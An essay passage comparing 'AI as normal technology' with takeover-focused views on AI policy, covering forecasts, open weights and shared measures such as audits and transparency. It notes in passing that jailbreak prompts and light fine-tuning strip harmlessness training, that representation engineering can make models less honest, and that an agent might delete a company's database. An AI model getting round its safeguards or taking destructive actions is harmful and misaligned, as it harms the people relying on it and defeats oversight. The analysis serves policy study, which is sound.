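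Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will be slow where mistakes do serious harm looks weaker. They relied on about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, most of which still used decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replied that individuals were bypassing cautious institutions, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky reported in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that AI was rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A system can be integral without acting on its own, but this adoption is less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

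They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says both predictions are already failing, but the evidence it cites is less conclusive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems had become better forecasters than the typical member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and might match them by mid-2027. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 usually beat people in one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But losing a debate does a person no harm, so the study did not test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

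In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team also agreed that AI systems would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. The 2026 critique notes that an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. One result in mathematics does not refute a forecast about independent scientific discovery, but it makes the forecast seem less likely to hold.

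That result weakens the claim that human performance is close to a natural limit in most fields, but it has less effect on the claim that society changes slowly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates predictions about AI's direction from predictions about its speed and scale, and the record so far is mixed in the same way. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still considers the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Governments would have to prepare for such a discontinuity before it happened.

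The essay's policies may be sound even if its forecasts are wrong. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which rejects the essay as a whole, accepts that the essay's conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could still hold.

### When better alignment helps the wrong person

Alignment research may not help against misuse, even though it seems an obvious measure for everyone to support. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to do little because a model rarely knows enough about its user to recognise a harmful purpose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise the possibility that it makes misuse easier.

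A dictator who wanted to use advanced AI to seize power would need a system fairly well aligned with the dictator's wishes, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that ignores instructions.

This conflict is avoidable in principle. A system aligned with everyone's interests instead of its owner's would refuse to help one group subjugate another. A system might also be aligned well enough not to take power for itself, but too poorly to serve a conspirator over several years. How much the two goals conflict in practice depends on the technique.

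Most chatbots are trained using ratings of their answers, given by people or another AI system, so that they become more likely to produce the kind of answer that rates highly. The aim is usually a helpful, honest and harmless model. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to criminals, and harmlessness is meant to offset this. But users keep finding prompts that get around this protection, and a small amount of further training can remove it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced one such training method, acknowledges that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

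Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty. Someone with access to a model's internals can use it to make the model less honest as easily as more honest. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it, has a similar weakness because an intruder can change the system too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about research on keeping a system's behaviour stable when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs. (Engineers call this robustness, which is different from the policy principle of the same name.) Such research would make a model harder to trick without directly making it more obedient. However, a perfectly stable system would be hard to redirect, which is dangerous if its developers chose its goals badly.

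The argument is a better guide for choosing between techniques than a reason to oppose alignment research. Companies will train models to be helpful anyway because customers pay for it, so stopping publicly funded research would not keep useful systems from criminals. A funder worried about both dangers could prioritize stability and methods for monitoring systems.

They turn to governance, and to the uniform improvements described earlier, because rules and institutions seldom force this choice. This suggests that such measures are safe to try, but shows little about how much they would achieve. Governance also has to work early, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume that society can no longer restrain a system able and inclined to take over once it is loose.

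### Open models

The rival views conflict most directly over publishing a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the measures that spread power, because it gives defenders and independent researchers a powerful tool and makes society less dependent on a few companies. They concede that it could also release a superintelligence beyond anyone's control, and that closed models make it easier to monitor how people use AI.

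Publishing a model's weights removes several barriers to misuse at once. While the weights are private, anyone who can talk to the model can try to trick it, but training it further requires permission from the company that hosts it, and changing its internal activity requires the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can do all three, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

A government can stop future open releases if AI turns out to be more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it can't undo earlier ones. This makes it hard to follow their advice to proceed cautiously and stay ready to change course. Open release is therefore the least robust of their proposals, even if it is a good choice under their own view of AI.

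A ban on open models is not robust either, because it concentrates power. Todd rejects both extremes, arguing that publishing everything would eventually mean publishing the ability to make advanced bioweapons, and that a single leading project could gain too much power and would have no backup if it went wrong. The AI Futures Project says that it does not want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, and that few safety groups, if any, do. Most participants thus seem to favour some openness with limits. They disagree about which abilities are too dangerous to publish, and a general argument for or against openness does not settle that.

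### Three lists of measures

Other measures attract much wider agreement. Todd looked for points on which respected experts agree and listed eleven priorities. The first seven are faster research on alignment and control, outside testing and the tracking of compute, emergency plans that include an off-switch, preparation for an international slowdown, a balance of power, better security at AI companies, and protection against engineered pandemics. The other four are preparing for later questions such as the treatment of digital minds, using AI to help with all this work, informing and training people, and improving the list.

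The Federation of American Scientists names three kinds of measure that several camps could support for different reasons: better testing, more transparency about what models can do and where companies deploy them, and government staff who understand the technology. The table compares both lists with the three "no regret" groups.

| Measure | Todd | Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" groups | Federation of American Scientists' shared measures |
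|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better testing | Yes | In part, through early warning and research | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Recommended, but not as a shared measure |
| Alignment research | First priority | Not named | Not named |
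| An off-switch or a slowdown | Yes | Not named | Not named |

The strongest evidence of agreement is a joint statement from people on opposing sides. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Two months later, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. All five want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and governments to build up their own expertise. They also want stronger whistleblower protection and "safe harbors", which shield outside researchers from legal trouble when they test a company's model.

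The lists were not drawn up independently. The Federation of American Scientists takes its description of the normal-technology camp partly from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the joint statement grew out of a workshop that some of its authors attended. Even so, people who disagree this sharply about the future had little reason to endorse each other's measures unless they thought they would help.

### Broad because effective, or because undemanding?

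Nearly all the measures the lists share produce information or expertise. A developer can disclose its methods, share its test results and protect its whistleblowers, and still release whatever it chooses. This may explain much of the agreement, since people who disagree about whether to stop a dangerous project can still support learning about it first.

That is a reasonable basis for agreement if someone acts on the information. In the earlier example, the reporting duty was valuable mostly because the government held back half of the budget until the reports arrived. The Federation of American Scientists wants policymakers to ask whether the evidence from any proposal will come in time to change course. If it won't, a reporting duty may only record what went wrong.

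The joint statement does contain one demanding point of agreement, which is that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, which it takes to include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. Enforcing this would restrain many organisations. Practice may be moving the other way, if Pendleton and colleagues are right that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can make it safe.

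Experts agreed on transparency, auditing and safe harbours, which are undemanding measures, but Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on them when they wrote their 2026 essay. They blame a political system with too many points at which someone can block a law.

It is harder to tell whether such measures change what developers do. The joint statement gives no example of an AI company that delayed a release or altered a model because of a disclosure rule or an outside audit. The nearest evidence in these debates comes from other industries. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, compare four self-driving car developers. Waymo was cautious and open about safety and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose self-driving unit was known for lax safety, had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

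They believe that safety failures helped cause the commercial failures. Four companies are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible. Regulators set standards and gathered evidence. Disclosure came with a penalty, and every company knew that regulators could revoke its licence.

Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to respond. Information about the product did less to change it than it did with cars, because researchers still disagree about how feeds affect teenagers' health. When a car hits someone, the public can see what happened and knows which company made the car.

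Some AI harms will be easy to trace to a particular system, such as when an agent deletes a company's database. Others will be harder to trace. If a fraudster could have used any of several models to write an email, investigators may never learn which one it was. Disclosure alone is likely to help least in such cases, and even less when regulators cannot check what developers tell them. Reports of training compute already have this problem.

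A law could make transparency more effective by attaching a consequence, such as letting a regulator suspend a release when an audit finds a serious fault. But this would revive the original dispute. Someone who fears a takeover would want the regulator to act on early signs of danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for evidence of harm and worry about giving one agency control over what companies may release.
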